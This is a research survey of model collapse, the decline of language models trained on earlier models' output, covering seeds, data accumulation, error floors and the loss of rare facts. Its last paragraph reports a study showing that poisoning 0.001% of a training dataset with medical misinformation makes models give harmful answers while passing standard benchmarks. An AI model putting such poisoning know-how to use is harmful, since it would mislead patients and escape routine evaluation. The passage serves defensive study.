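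Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual measures reveal a problem. The first round with carried-over parameters fits this claim, since the gap rose to 15.8 while the MMLU score hardly moved. The claim is harder to reconcile with a variant in which the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. The gap in that variant peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the MMLU score was about 25%, the level of random guessing, and the model had become worse at recognising occupations. The gap may have shrunk only because the model was making more mistakes about everyone.

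Perplexity improved throughout, falling from 16.1 to 10.6 in the chain where the gap reached 19.4. Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training text, which became easier to predict as it grew more uniform. In the OPT-125m experiment, perplexity rose because Shumailov and colleagues tested every generation on the same human text. Falling perplexity in these chains is therefore not evidence that the models are sound unless it is measured on human-written text.

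### Repetition caused by the random numbers

Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence every time, and researchers often fix the seed so that others can repeat their work. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that a fixed seed can by itself cause a rapid collapse.

They used vLLM, a program for running language models. If it receives a batch of prompts with one seed, it uses the same random draws for every prompt. Each text on its own is a proper sample from the model, but if the draws happen to favour a certain word at the twentieth position, that word will appear there in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the word more probable there, and if the next generation reuses the seed, the same draws favour it again.

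Liu and Han tested eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on 2,100 of the results. For one model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of distinct four-word sequences changed as follows over three generations:

| Random seeds | Start | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One seed for all prompts, reused every generation | 98% | 15% |
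| One seed for all prompts, new every generation | 98% | 96% |
| A separate seed for each prompt, reused every generation | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| A separate seed for each prompt, new every generation | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The rapid loss occurred only when the prompts shared their random draws and those draws recurred. Under those conditions, seven of the eight models lost most of their variety, ending between 4.5% and 38%. With separate, new seeds, all seven stayed at 98% or above. The damage also persisted after its cause was removed. In the first chain in the table, one phrase ended up in every text, and it still appeared in 46% of texts when Liu and Han gave the same trained model a separate seed for each prompt.

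Correcting the seeds did not make the chains stable. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, and by generation 3 the perplexity of their text, as scored by another model, had risen by at least a third and at most roughly doubled. The other three became incoherent. In the worst case, Granite-3.3-2B, 93% of the texts contained long runs of symbols. Its diversity score was still nearly perfect because hardly any four-word sequence occurred twice.

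Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in a published experiment that Kazdan and colleagues ran with Gemma-2-27B. In one iteration of the released data, three quarters of the entries were texts that each occurred 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han did not check other published work. The fault cannot explain the repetition in the OPT-125m experiment, which used beam search, a method that makes no random draws. It is also unlikely to explain the results in *SIGMA*, because Gu and colleagues gave each passage its own seed.

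### How far the results carry over

Apart from Gemma-2-27B, the models in these experiments have between 125 million and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily have repeated their work with larger models but decided against it because of the carbon emissions. It isn't clear whether larger models would hold up better. Xie and Hu report that they are more prone to collapse. Among the code models, the largest kept the biggest share of its score, but on HumanEval+ the smallest kept the second-biggest share.

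The loops are also harsher than the web in some respects. Most of them replaced all earlier text in every generation, whereas text accumulates on the web. People also choose what to publish on the web and correct some of it first, while *SIGMA* and the OPT-125m experiment used whatever the model wrote. The other studies used filters that were crude substitutes for human choice, and the filter for stories made the results worse. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be weaker in realistic training.

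In other respects, the loops are milder tests than they appear. All began with a model already trained on a large amount of human text, and most kept using human-written prompts. Proskurina and colleagues, for example, kept the first 30 tokens of biographies that average 78 tokens. A chain of models trained from scratch on text without human-written openings could do worse.

Apart from the OPT-125m experiment, most of these results come from one or two runs per condition, and most chains lasted only three to six generations. That makes small differences unreliable. When Liu and Han repeated one chain on a different group of computers, the share of distinct sequences changed by up to seven percentage points. Variation of that size is far too small to explain a fall from 98% to 15%, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two filters.

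Some decline occurred in every study, with beam search or random sampling, with or without restarts, and on every kind of text. Its speed and form differed between designs. Repetition is the best-known symptom, but three of Liu and Han's models became incoherent without repeating themselves. Restarting had an advantage in *SIGMA* and in the biographies. Liu and Han saw none in StableLM-2-1.6B over five generations, but the two chains in *SIGMA* had not separated by the fifth generation either.

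The evidence that adding a little human text helps is weaker. In the OPT-125m experiment, performance declined only slightly when 10% of the original articles were kept. But a larger share of new human stories had little effect on variety, and 5% of fresh material had no measurable benefit for the code model. These three tests differ in the task, the measure of success, and whether the human text was old or new, so they cannot establish how much human text a chain of models needs.

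## Mixing human and generated text

How much human text a chain of models needs depends on whether the old text is kept when new text is added. Most of the chains described so far discarded the old text in every generation, whereas the web and developers' own collections mostly keep it. Theorists have proved that, for simple models, keeping the old text makes the error level off instead of continuing to grow.

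### Three ways to handle the old text

Under replacement, each generation's synthetic data replaces all earlier data. Under accumulation, each model trains on the original human text plus all the synthetic text generated since. With a fixed data budget, text also accumulates, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size, because developers cannot keep increasing the amount of data they train on. In *Position*, a paper arguing that the public has misunderstood model collapse, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) suggest that this third arrangement may be the most realistic.

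One of the 1,000 drug reports mentions dizziness. If each model again copies frequencies perfectly, then under replacement there is an 83% chance that mentions of dizziness will have disappeared from the training data for good by the time the tenth model is trained. Under accumulation they can't disappear, because the original report is still there, but they can become rarer. The tenth model trains on 10,000 reports, 9,000 of them generated, and there is a 6% chance that none of the generated reports mentions dizziness. The share of reports that mention it would then have fallen from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

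If the tenth model instead trains on 1,000 reports drawn from those 10,000, the original report has only a 10% chance of being among them. The model may therefore learn nothing about the dizziness, but a later model can still learn about it from the full collection.

### Ten generations of linear regression

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement and accumulation in linear regression, where the error has an exact formula. Suppose a model estimates the price of a flat by multiplying each of *d* features, such as floor area and age, by a weight and adding up the results. Real prices follow a formula of this kind, plus random scatter with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from *T* real sales. It then uses those weights, with the same amount of scatter, to generate new prices for the same flats, and the next model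 learns from the generated prices.

The error of a model is the average squared gap between its predictions and the true formula. For the first model, the expected error is

*V* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

With ten features, 111 sales and a scatter of 1, *V* is 0.1.

The first model's weights contain a mistake, *e*₁. Under replacement, the second model inherits this mistake and adds another, *e*₂, because its sample is also finite. The tenth model's total mistake is *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*₁₀. These mistakes are independent and equally large on average, so their expected squares add up, and the error after *n* generations is *nV*. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had proved this in earlier work.

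Under accumulation, the second model trains on two equal batches. The real prices point to the true weights plus *e*₁, and the generated prices point to the true weights plus *e*₁ + *e*₂. The model fits the average of the two, so its mistake is *e*₁ + *e*₂/2. Repeating the calculation for the third model gives *e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/3, and the pattern continues. Squaring turns each 1/*i* into 1/*i*², so the expected error is

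*V* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations follow. For ten generations it is 1.55.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a chain that discards all old data but generates more each time, so that the tenth model trains on ten batches from the ninth. Each new mistake is then smaller, and the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit but grows slowly. It reaches 2.9 after ten generations and 10 after about 12,000 generations. The table gives the tenth model's error in the example with flats, along with two comparisons without generated data.

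| What the tenth model trains on | Error as a multiple of *V* | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One batch from the ninth model (replacement) | 10 | 1.00 |
| Ten batches from the ninth model | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| The real batch and nine generated ones (accumulation) | 1.55 | 0.155 |
| The real batch alone | 1 | 0.10 |
| Ten batches of real sales | 0.09 | 0.009 |

Accumulation stops the error from growing but doesn't reduce the original error, *e*₁, which remains in full in every generation because each generated batch repeats it. The model would do better without the nine generated batches, and about 17 times better with ten batches of real sales.

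### Accumulation in language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each generation, the current model wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the earlier stories or was added to them. The table shows the models' perplexity on stories like the originals.

| Model (parameters) | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement |
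|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million) | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-2 (9 million), temperature 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 |
| Llama 2 (12 million) | 7.8 | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama 2 (42 million) | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 2 (126 million) | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 |

The models generated text at a temperature of 1, except in the second row, which used a lower temperature. Every model improved slightly under accumulation and got worse under replacement. At the lower temperature, GPT-2's perplexity under replacement reached about 19,000 by the tenth generation.

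The extra training probably explains the improvement, since a model that trains on four collections gets about four times as many adjustments. In a separate test on a fifth of the stories, GPT-2's perplexity fell from 12.9 to 7.3 when it trained on the same text three times instead of once. But extra training doesn't explain why accumulating text worked better than replacing it, because GPT-2's perplexity still rose, to 8.8, when it trained on an equally large collection written entirely by its predecessor.

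These tests covered so few generations that a quarter of the training text was still original by the fourth, whereas the regression formula covers chains in which the original share falls towards zero. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote the original stories in TinyStories, so the experiment measured how well a chain preserves fairly uniform, model-written text rather than human writing.

Results were more mixed for other kinds of model. Under accumulation, the error stayed roughly constant for a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules, but it rose for one that generates faces, though much more slowly than under replacement. The faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which an image model deteriorated quickly despite accumulation. In that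 experiment, each generation seems to have added twice as much synthetic data as the existing collection contained.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the theory to maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. Under standard assumptions, accumulating data prevents collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, and the sample size needs to grow only very slowly with the number of generations. The paper also constructs artificial cases that violate those assumptions, in which collapse comes arbitrarily fast even though the same method would find the right answer given enough real data.

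### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*, finding that collapse can occur even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic. They studied a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data, in which the synthetic share *p* stays constant while the total amount of data grows. The synthetic data can come from any source that differs systematically from reality.

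In the example with flats, suppose the generated prices follow slightly wrong weights. With unlimited data, the model fits a compromise between the two sets of weights, which lies a fraction *p* of the way from the true ones to the wrong ones. If *c*² is the average squared gap between the wrong formula and the true one, the compromise has an error of *p*²*c*². With *n* examples in all, and *n* much larger than *d*, the total error is approximately

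σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*².

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, which remains as a floor. Dohmatob and colleagues call this floor strong model collapse. The only ways to remove it are to cut the synthetic share towards zero or make the synthetic data accurate.

The floor can be very low when the synthetic share is small. With 100 features and both σ² and *c*² equal to 1, a 1% share gives a floor of 0.0001. Ordinary sampling error stays above that until the training set reaches a million examples, so a developer with 10,000 examples would hardly notice the contamination. A 10% share raises the floor to 0.01, which matters from about 10,000 examples onwards.

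The floor also differs from the runaway decline under replacement, where each generation is worse than the last. A model at the floor does not get worse, but its developer gains almost nothing from collecting more of the same mixture. This is still a serious problem because developers have relied on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which error falls as data and models grow.

Both theorems can describe the same chain. In the regression example, accumulation keeps the error below 0.165 forever, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues count as avoiding collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* would count the same chain as collapsed, because ten times as much data has brought no improvement, whereas ten batches of real sales would have cut the error to 0.009.

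Dohmatob and colleagues proved their result for linear models and for a simplified kind of neural network in which training adjusts only the last layer. In tests on handwritten digits, fully trained two-layer networks also stopped improving as the data grew. The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-2 models trained on a mixture of children's stories and another GPT-2's imitations improved more slowly when the share of imitations was larger. Dohmatob and colleagues expect the improvement to stop eventually, but they observed only the slowdown.

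In their theory, larger models suffer more from collapse when the synthetic data is poor, but this can reverse once a model has enough parameters to fit every training example. Among GPT-2 models trained only on imitations, the deeper ones did better with fewer than 10 billion tokens and worse with more than 30 billion.

### Weighting the two kinds of data

A developer who can tell human from generated text could give the generated text less weight in training. Dohmatob and colleagues show that this doesn't remove the error floor, because any fixed weight on faulty data leaves some error. With plenty of real data, the best weight therefore approaches zero. In a simulation with 10,000 real examples and 100 features, ignoring the generated data worked best.

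They also examined repeated mixing, in which each generation combines real data with the output of the latest model. After enough rounds, error again falls as the amount of data grows. In a simulation with equal shares of real and generated data, however, the result was still worse than training on the real half alone. If the real share shrinks towards zero, the error grows with every round, as it does when generated data replaces real data.

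Generated data can be worth including when older human data is no longer available. Suppose each generation receives a fresh batch of real sales and an equally large batch from the previous model, and nobody keeps the older batches. If the real batch gets weight *w*, the regression error settles at

*V* × (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²) / (1 − (1 − *w*)²).

With real data alone, this is *V*. Equal weights reduce it to 0.67*V*, and giving the real data a weight of about 0.62 produces the lowest value, 0.62*V*. That weight is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites a paper called *Golden ratio weighting prevents model collapse*. The generated prices help here because they carry information from earlier sales that the developer has lost. Unlike the faulty data in *Strong Model Collapse*, they have no fixed bias, and the fresh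 sales keep correcting them.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Disagreements about whether a chain has collapsed are often disagreements about the word. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions in use:

- the average error on real data rises catastrophically;
- the average error rises at all, compared with training on real data alone;
- the average error grows without limit over the generations;
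- the variance of the output shrinks towards zero;
- additional data brings a different rate of improvement than it did with real data;
- whole groups within the data disappear or blur together;
- the tail disappears;
- the model produces things that the original data would not have contained.

Two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on a growing mixture of real photographs of faces and its own pictures. A standard score for the difference between real and generated images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the score had got worse, and wrote that real data "only delays the inevitable degradation". Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that collapse had been avoided because the score had stopped getting worse. Alemohammad and colleagues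 were using the second definition in the list, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues were using the third.

Researchers can also choose to judge collapse by the average of many chains or by a single chain. The two can differ as sharply as they do for the variance of a bell curve. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* argues for judging single chains, because a developer can't afford to train a large model many times and average the results. Ott takes the same view.

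Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error, because real developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. They do expect some of the tail to disappear, though they can't say how much or how fast. Two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so their forecast is not an independent check on it. But they acknowledge that the paper's proofs concern average error, and that nobody had connected the other definitions of collapse to the way data accumulates. The missing glasses in the generated faces suggest that this gap matters, because a model can keep a stable average error while producing fewer and fewer rare cases.

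### How much human data is enough?

The amount of human data in results from 2025 and 2026 ranges from one example per generation to millions of human examples for every generated one. These results apply to different models and provide different guarantees.

The most demanding figure comes from *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026), which treats a model as a list of probabilities for *n* possible outputs. Each generation adds human and generated outputs in a fixed ratio μ, and all the data accumulates. The paper derives a ratio that guarantees the model will settle near a stable state. This ratio rises steeply as the rarest output becomes rarer. At a temperature of 1 and with perfect training, it is roughly 2/δ², where δ is the rarest output's probability in human text. In the four-word example, where "that" has a probability of 0.08, the guarantee requires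 about 312 human words for every generated one.

That ratio is sufficient, but the theorem doesn't show that a smaller one would fail. In the same idealised case, Marchi and colleagues' equation for the chain reduces to a steady pull towards the human distribution, so any positive share of human data would eventually be enough. A minimum share can exist when the temperature differs from 1 or training is inaccurate, but the theorem doesn't give its value.

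The bound is high partly because it uses a strict measure, the Fisher-Rao distance. Suppose two models split 10,000 outputs between them, and each spreads its probability evenly over its own half. The ordinary straight-line distance between their lists of probabilities is only 0.02, and it approaches zero as the number of outputs grows. The Fisher-Rao distance is π/2, its maximum, however many outputs there are. An earlier analysis using straight-line distance suggested that about *n* human examples for each generated one, where *n* is the number of possible outputs, would keep the error on the order of 1/*n*. Under the stricter measure, Marchi and colleagues propose a ratio of slightly more than *n* to the power 5/2. For a thousand outputs, that is over 30 million human examples for each generated one, which no developer could supply.

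News reports in June 2026 were far more hopeful. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reported that tiny amounts of real human data may prevent collapse. A French article on the same question, *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), named the journal *Physical Review Letters* as its source. The study behind these reports is probably a later version of *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which found that a single outside data point in each generation can be enough to prevent collapse, even with unlimited samples from the model itself.

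Jangjoo and colleagues proved this for exponential families, a class of fairly simple distributions that includes the bell curve. Their examples are the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets, and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of emergency calls in a night. Without outside data, the Poisson chain ends up predicting zero calls forever. One real observation per generation gives a small but constant pull back towards the truth. In some models, regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, also prevents collapse, but it pulls the chain towards the designer's assumptions. It did not prevent collapse in the Poisson example, although one real observation per generation did.

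A model that avoids collapse in this sense can still be inaccurate. In the Poisson case, the formula implies that the estimated average keeps fluctuating around the true one, with a variance equal to the true average divided by twice the number of outside points per generation. With one outside point, the estimate is about as accurate as one made from two real observations, even if each model also trains on thousands of generated ones. If the true average is five calls a night, the estimate will typically be off by about 1.6.

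The estimate is worse for rare events. If the event happens once in ten nights, the estimate is below a tenth of the true rate about half the time. The chain can always recover, but a model trained while the estimate is that low would treat the event as almost impossible. Jangjoo and colleagues also caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than their theory assumes.

*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, September 2026) reports on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that changes the training procedure instead of setting a minimum for human data. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the same method. It builds on the observation that a model gives unusually high probabilities to the words in its own text. Training therefore skips any word to which the model already gives a probability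 above a threshold, such as 0.9. This reduces the influence of predictable, probably generated passages and gives more influence to rarer words in the tail of the distribution.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 and Gemma 3 language models, an image generator and mixtures of bell curves. In the language experiments, each of six stages added a new batch of human text, while the latest model rewrote all the earlier batches. The human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. This is harsher than accumulation, even though the dataset grows, because human text lasts only one stage before it is rewritten. Models trained with the new method could use more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance declined.

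The threshold must be chosen carefully. In a demonstration with a single bell curve, a threshold of 0.85 greatly delayed the loss of variance, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) examined focal loss, a related method that reduces the influence of confident predictions without skipping them. Focal loss left a model trained on its own output underconfident, though a single temperature change largely corrected this.

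## How lost information turns into false statements

A chain of models can lose a fact without stating a falsehood. If every new report about a drug omits dizziness as a side effect, each report may still be accurate about the effects it mentions. But when someone asks whether the drug can make an elderly patient dizzy, the model may falsely answer no. Whether it does depends on what training rewards, the sampling settings, and where people publish the answers.

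### Matching the text and matching the world

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what writers wrote, whether or not they were right. Suppose 70% of the pages about a medieval battle give the right year and 30% give the same wrong one. A model that matches these frequencies exactly has an average penalty of 0.61 when predicting the year. A model that gave the right year 99% of the time would have an average penalty of 1.39, so training would push it back towards giving the wrong year 30% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem as "garbage in, garbage out", because large bodies of text contain many factual errors, which a model may reproduce after pretraining.

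Plain resampling leaves the expected share of every claim unchanged, true or false, so repeated copying does not make text less accurate on average. If 70% of the original pages give the right year for a battle, a closed chain that runs until only one year is left will end with the right year 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. But someone who reads only the last generation's pages can't see that the original pages disagreed.

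Resampling alone therefore does not make a chain less truthful. Sometimes the cause is that the world changes while the text stays the same. The other causes are how models produce answers and how people reuse them.

### Guessing about rare facts

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

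Their explanation concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell from millions of examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. That birthday has to appear in its training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often such a fact will be missing. The share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a species not yet in the log.

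Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training set concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of similar questions will concern people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. Sentences about someone's birthday usually give a date, so a model that matches the text will give one too, and for these people it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model with only pretraining to answer at least 20% of such questions incorrectly.

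They prove a version of this for any training method. Let *s* be the share of facts seen once, *N* the number of training examples and *m* the number of possible wrong answers to each question. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

*s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model can reduce its penalty by correcting the mismatch. With 100 million examples, *s* at 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, a model with no mismatch has an error rate of at least 18%. With a million examples, this minimum drops to just under 8%.

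The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. In a chain of models, this can hold only for the first generation. Suppose 1,000 obituaries each give one person's birthday, and a model writes 1,000 new obituaries by resampling them. About 368 of the people will be missing. When users ask the next model about all 1,000 people, it will guess the missing birthdays and get roughly 367 of them wrong. If the users publish its answers, a third model will train on about 633 right dates and 367 wrong ones. The wrong dates look like the right ones, so even a perfect copy of this text gives the wrong birthday for roughly 37% of the people.

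Real networks can also be more confident in their guesses than the frequencies justify. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned only how common each answer was overall. Their performance then stayed flat for a period almost proportional to the number of people. When they began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training text. They were still less confident about these people than about the ones they had learned, so their probabilities gave some indication of which answers were unreliable.

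When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced how much the model eventually forgot but did not prevent the early drop. Further training on a subset of the original people did not cause this damage. A chain of models in which each generation starts from the previous one's parameters may be at similar risk, because each model would learn its predecessor's guesses about unfamiliar people or things as if they were new facts.

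One wrong answer can also lead to others in the same text, since the model chooses each word to fit the words before it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, collected questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with another false claim. When tested on those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a model can make a false statement even when it hasn't lost the fact, and the next model in a chain still learns from that statement.

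### How the most common answer takes over

A low temperature favours whichever answer is most common. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each answer's probability and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If each new model learns the resulting frequencies exactly, the share of texts that give the true answer changes as follows:

| Answers in the original text | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
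|---|---|---|---|---|
| True 40%, one false answer 60% | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |
| True 60%, one false answer 40% | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| True 40%, three false answers 20% each | 40% | 57% | 84% | 99% |

The calculation treats each answer as a single word. Real claims come in many wordings, and the temperature also affects the choice among those.

The truth starts at 40% in both the first and last rows, but its share falls when there is one shared error and rises when there are three different ones. Mistakes that people make independently tend to differ, as random guesses about a birthday do, so a low temperature can remove them if the right answer is still the most common. A popular misconception is the same mistake repeated many times, and a low temperature makes it more common.

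New discoveries are at a disadvantage too, because they begin as a minority view. If the nurse's post about dizziness contradicts 100 older pages that call the drug harmless for the elderly, the ratio of true to false claims falls from 1 to 100 to 1 to 10,000 in a single generation. The decline is slower at milder settings. At a temperature of 0.9, a true claim that starts in 40% of texts, with a single false claim in the rest, still appears in 24% after ten generations.

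Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues point out that greedy decoding and beam search have a similar bias, even when the model matches its training text perfectly. A developer who chooses such settings to get tidier prose may therefore also make the model favor the most common claim where its training texts disagree about facts.

### Repetition that looks like confirmation

People often trust a claim more when they find it in several places, which is sensible if the sources are independent. Suppose a question has two equally plausible answers, and five writers look into it independently, each with an 80% chance of being right. If all five agree, the odds that they are right are 1,024 to 1. If only one writer looked into it and the other four copied the answer, the odds are only 4 to 1, even though the five pages may look the same.

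*When AI summaries become your sources*, a 2026 blog post, describes how this happens inside a company. An employee uses a launch note to produce a page of frequently asked questions, which gives the company a second document but no new evidence. Meanwhile, the record of the original decision may go out of date or become harder to find. According to the post, the danger is that a claim seems settled because it appears so often, even though every copy comes from a single error.

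Pretraining has no built-in correction for repeated errors. Each page that repeats a claim makes a model more likely to repeat it too, whether the page's writer checked the claim or took it from a chatbot. Deleting duplicate pages removes only near-identical copies, and a model can easily state one mistake in fifty different ways. A model may have low confidence in a wrong date that appears once in its training data, which could warn of the error. If the date appears on fifty pages, it will look as well established as a famous person's birthday, and that warning is lost.

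Bhavneet Singh, an independent researcher, argues that generative AI produces claims faster than people can check them, and that overloaded reviewers then become worse at checking. He also argues that errors reinforce themselves when models take in synthetic text. His argument is conceptual and does not establish how often this happens.

### Experiments that tested facts

Most experiments on chains of models have measured variety or perplexity, but a few have tested factual accuracy directly. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) used Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters that can follow instructions. In each generation they fine-tuned it lightly on 8,000 short passages based on Wikipedia, of which the previous generation's model had written 25%, 50% or 100%. They then asked each model 100 questions on each of five MMLU subjects, including world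 religions and American history.

Keisha and colleagues describe three stages. In the first, the model answers as well as before. In the second, it still gives short, well-formed answers, but more of them are wrong. In the third, it stops answering the question, and its score approaches the 25% expected from guessing. The chain with 100% synthetic text reached the third stage, while the other two remained in the second. They call the process knowledge collapse, referring to a model's knowledge rather than a society's.

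One example is a question about why the Spanish came to the Americas, based on a passage about Hernán Cortés. The original model chose the correct answer, to expand Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. In the chain with 25% synthetic text, the generation 4 model still answered correctly. By generation 6, the model answered that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936, and added that "the text explicitly states" this. With 50% synthetic text, the same wrong answer appeared by generation 4.

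Individual examples like this are weak evidence, because answers can change in either direction. On a question about ancient India, the original model was wrong, and the chain with 25% synthetic text was right for several generations before becoming wrong again. The Cortés example is also inconsistent, because generation 0 is listed as wrong in the chain with 100% synthetic text, even though it should be the same untouched model in all three chains.

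The format of the prompt also affected the scores. On American history questions, a model trained on 50% synthetic text stayed above chance until about generation 8 if the prompt asked for a short answer, but fell to chance by generation 6 if the prompt began with several worked examples. The model contained the same facts under both prompts, so part of the measured decline must come from losing the ability to handle the prompt.

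Fluency survives only partly. Keisha and colleagues report that a gibberish detector gave the output worse scores over time at every proportion of synthetic text. The output mainly kept the form of a confident answer. At 100% synthetic text, one automatic measure meant to check whether the model's response agreed with the correct answer even improved late in the chain, because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with that answer.

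The decline was much slower when the training passages matched the subject of the test. On questions about world religions, accuracy fell by about 0.84 percentage points per generation with general Wikipedia passages, but only about 0.05 with passages about religion. The benefit did not extend to other subjects.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested factual memory without having the model answer questions. For each paragraph of the training text, they wrote five pairs of sentences, each with one true and one false, and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. For example, one pair described the album *South of Heaven* as the band Slayer's second collaboration with the producer Rick Rubin (true) and as their first (false). Choosing at random would score 50% on average.

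The table covers all six stages of their experiment for a Llama model with about a billion parameters and ordinary training. In the experiment, models rewrite the older text as new human text arrives. In the grammar test, the model chooses between a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

| Stage | Facts from the first batch | Facts from all batches | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
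| 1 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 75.1% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 65.3% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 73.7% | 66.9% | 66.1% |
| 4 | 71.3% | 68.0% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 66.8% | 68.6% | 66.8% |
| 6 | 64.3% | 69.2% | 63.3% |

After five rounds of rewriting, the model had lost about half of its advantage over guessing on the first batch. Its total score across all the batches still rose, presumably because that test includes text the model hadn't yet seen in the early stages. Fresh text can hide the loss of older facts if a developer looks only at the total, but it doesn't always make up for that loss. A Gemma model's total score rose from 67.7% to 74.7% by the third stage and fell back to 68.1% by the sixth, even though every stage added new human text. The models' grammar declined along with their knowledge of facts.

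The original version of a passage that models repeatedly rewrote describes how the basketball player Michael Jordan admitted to gambling losses and reckless decisions. By the fourth stage, the text quotes him as saying, "I have never gambled in my life." By the fifth, it reports that the National Basketball Association (NBA) fined him $50,000, and the sixth version connects the fine with his gambling. The NBA never fined him for gambling. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues think the fine probably came from a true report that his team, the Chicago Bulls, was fined after he changed his shirt number without notice. If so, the models attached a real fine to the wrong person and the wrong reason.

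Standard validation scores may not reveal the early stages of such a decline. In *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), the spread of a model's predictions narrowed well before those scores got worse.

Other evidence is less alarming. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) present a tool that screens training text for signs of synthetic data. They repeat the claim from earlier work that fluency is the last thing to go. When they fine-tuned a model on contaminated text, they found no loss of accuracy from the contamination, but their test was small and none of the text had been through more than one generation. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the evidence on the severity of collapse as "fragmented" because researchers use different measures and tools. The experiments with Gemma and Llama show that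 factual accuracy can fall in a chain of small models, but they do not give a rate that would apply to a large commercial model.

### Misinformation in unverified text

Even a small share of false statements in the training text can affect a model. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training dataset, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical errors. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that covers the study, harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. The corrupted models still did as well as clean ones on the public tests that researchers routinely use to judge medical models.

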